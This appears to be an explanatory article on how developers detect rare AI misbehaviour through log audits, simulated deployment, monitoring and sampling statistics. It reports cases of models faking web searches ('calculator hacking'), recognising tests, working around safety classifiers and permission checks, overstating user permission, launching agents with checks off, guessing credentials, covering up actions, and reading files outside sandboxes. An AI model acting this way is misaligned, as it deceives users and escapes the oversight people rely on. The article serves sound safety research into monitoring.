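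Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Worsening mood is therefore a useful signal but not a strong one. If it occurs in 10% of conversations, and those are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they account for only 18% of the conversations with violations. Looking for worsening mood would also tend to miss the silent search failure, because a user who believes the agent's "no matches found" has no reason to get upset.

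Clustering the diagnoses reproduced known differences between models, such as GPT-5's tone being less colloquial than GPT-4o's. This suggests that the readers notice real differences, at least for common traits.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

OpenAI also uses real conversations to look for misbehaviour before a release. The method, as described by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, works as follows:

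1. Take a random sample of conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use a model with fixed instructions to count each known kind.
5. After the release, count again on real traffic and compare.

One reason for using real conversations is that models can often recognise a test. When asked whether conversations were tests, GPT-5.2 flagged at least 98.9% of those from each group of standard tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

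The best-known finding is calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have caught this before the release. They ran that test afterwards, so it shows that automated auditing can find the behaviour, but not that auditing was the first to find it. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the four releases they studied, so there is only one example to support the method's ability to find new problems.

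Calculator hacking wasn't especially rare. It occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4's real traffic, so a sample of 700,000 would contain almost 250 cases. The simulation had predicted only 1.7 per 100,000, about 21 times too low, mostly because the simulated environments differed from the real ones. Without those differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

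For agents, the environment is harder to copy because each step depends on files and tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent Codex by OpenAI employees, using a language model to generate the tool results. At first, a judge comparing a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator could use the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network access. Access to the original run is especially relevant to the silent search failure, because a simulator that returned the correct search results would remove the bug.

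### What "nothing new" means

For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues set a detection threshold of about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would produce 20 cases on average and would have a 99.5% chance of producing at least ten. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, so the chance of at least one kind producing fewer than ten cases is at most 5%.

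The threshold depends on the assumption that the audit always finds a behaviour with at least ten cases in the sample. If the audit detects only half the cases and needs ten detected ones, the threshold doubles to about 0.006%. If it consistently classifies the behaviour as ordinary work, a larger sample doesn't help.

This method will usually miss very rare failures, even with a perfect audit. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimated rates by reweighting, as discussed earlier. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* also introduces LASER, a tool that samples repeatedly from embeddings and uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to choose conversations worth evaluating.

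Outside researchers can run a similar simulation on public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had OpenAI's models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies about as often as in real use. A behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of this size, but one case is rarely enough to establish a pattern. To have a 95% chance of appearing at least ten times, it has to occur in about 0.016% of replies.

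Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents as for the others. WildChat is mostly short chats from 2023 and 2024, so it contains few of the situations in which agents fail.

### Transcript reviews in system cards

Developers publish some of their transcript reviews in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, draws on automated monitoring of internal use, screening of training runs, and expert reading of hundreds of transcripts.

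The monitoring detected the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. Very rarely, the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Together these incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs). The share of transcripts affected could be higher. If each transcript contained 30 completions and at most one incident, a rate of 0.01% would affect 30 in 10,000 transcripts, compared with the 20 in 10,000.

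Anthropic also found that some training environments in which the model operated a computer had accidentally rewarded it for guessing passwords and other credentials. The model began to do the same in environments that hadn't been part of the training. Anthropic then checked every environment of this type and removed the affected ones from future training. Training logs record what the model was rewarded for, so developers can use them to find the cause of a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

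Monitoring can find far rarer events when it covers enough transcripts. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, for an earlier Anthropic model, reports that automated monitoring found clear cover-ups by early versions of the model in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. At a rate of one in a million, a random sample of 250,000 transcripts would have a 78% chance of containing no cases. The model's internal activity also suggested that it represented its actions as deceptive even where its written output and reasoning were ambiguous, so monitoring the text alone could easily miss such cases.

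Tests designed to provoke a behaviour produce far more cases. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain the model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, or more than 50. However, it was also more likely than earlier models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

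### How many cases did everyone miss?

A case found in a real log proves that the behaviour exists, but nobody can say what share of cases a method finds without a full list of them.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts can put an upper limit on the number of missed cases, but for rare behaviour the sample must be very large. If a reader who recognises every case finds none in 30,000 unflagged transcripts, the rate among all unflagged transcripts is probably below 1 in 10,000. A log of 10 million transcripts could still contain almost 1,000 missed cases.

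Comparing two independent searches requires less reading. Suppose a model reader finds 80 cases and employees report 20, of which the model also found 16, or 80%. If the model found the same share of all cases, there are about 100 in total, and both searches missed about 16 of them.

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind when its model reader reviewed tens of millions of internal coding-agent runs, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. The model found every incident that employees had reported, as well as others nobody had reported. The calculation would then put the number of missed incidents at zero, which may be too low because employees mostly report failures they can see, and those are probably easier for a model to spot too. Employees and the model could both miss a silent search failure, for example.

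Test sets with known answers have a similar weakness. Sheahan measured how well models detect misbehaviour, using a set built from real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke failures. The set was designed to contain a higher proportion of problems than real use. Stronger models did better. But people had to recognise a problem before they could label it, so the set can't be used to measure how often models miss problems that people also miss.

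An outside partner testing Fable 5.1 noticed that the model had used a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox, an incident Anthropic rates as low severity. The partner investigated and found an earlier case that had been missed, in which the previous model, Fable 5, used the same flaw. Anthropic says that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught the sandbox incident and several more serious incidents in hacking tests. It also says that its automated behavioural audit covers some areas thinly, including tasks with very long transcripts and tasks with several agents.
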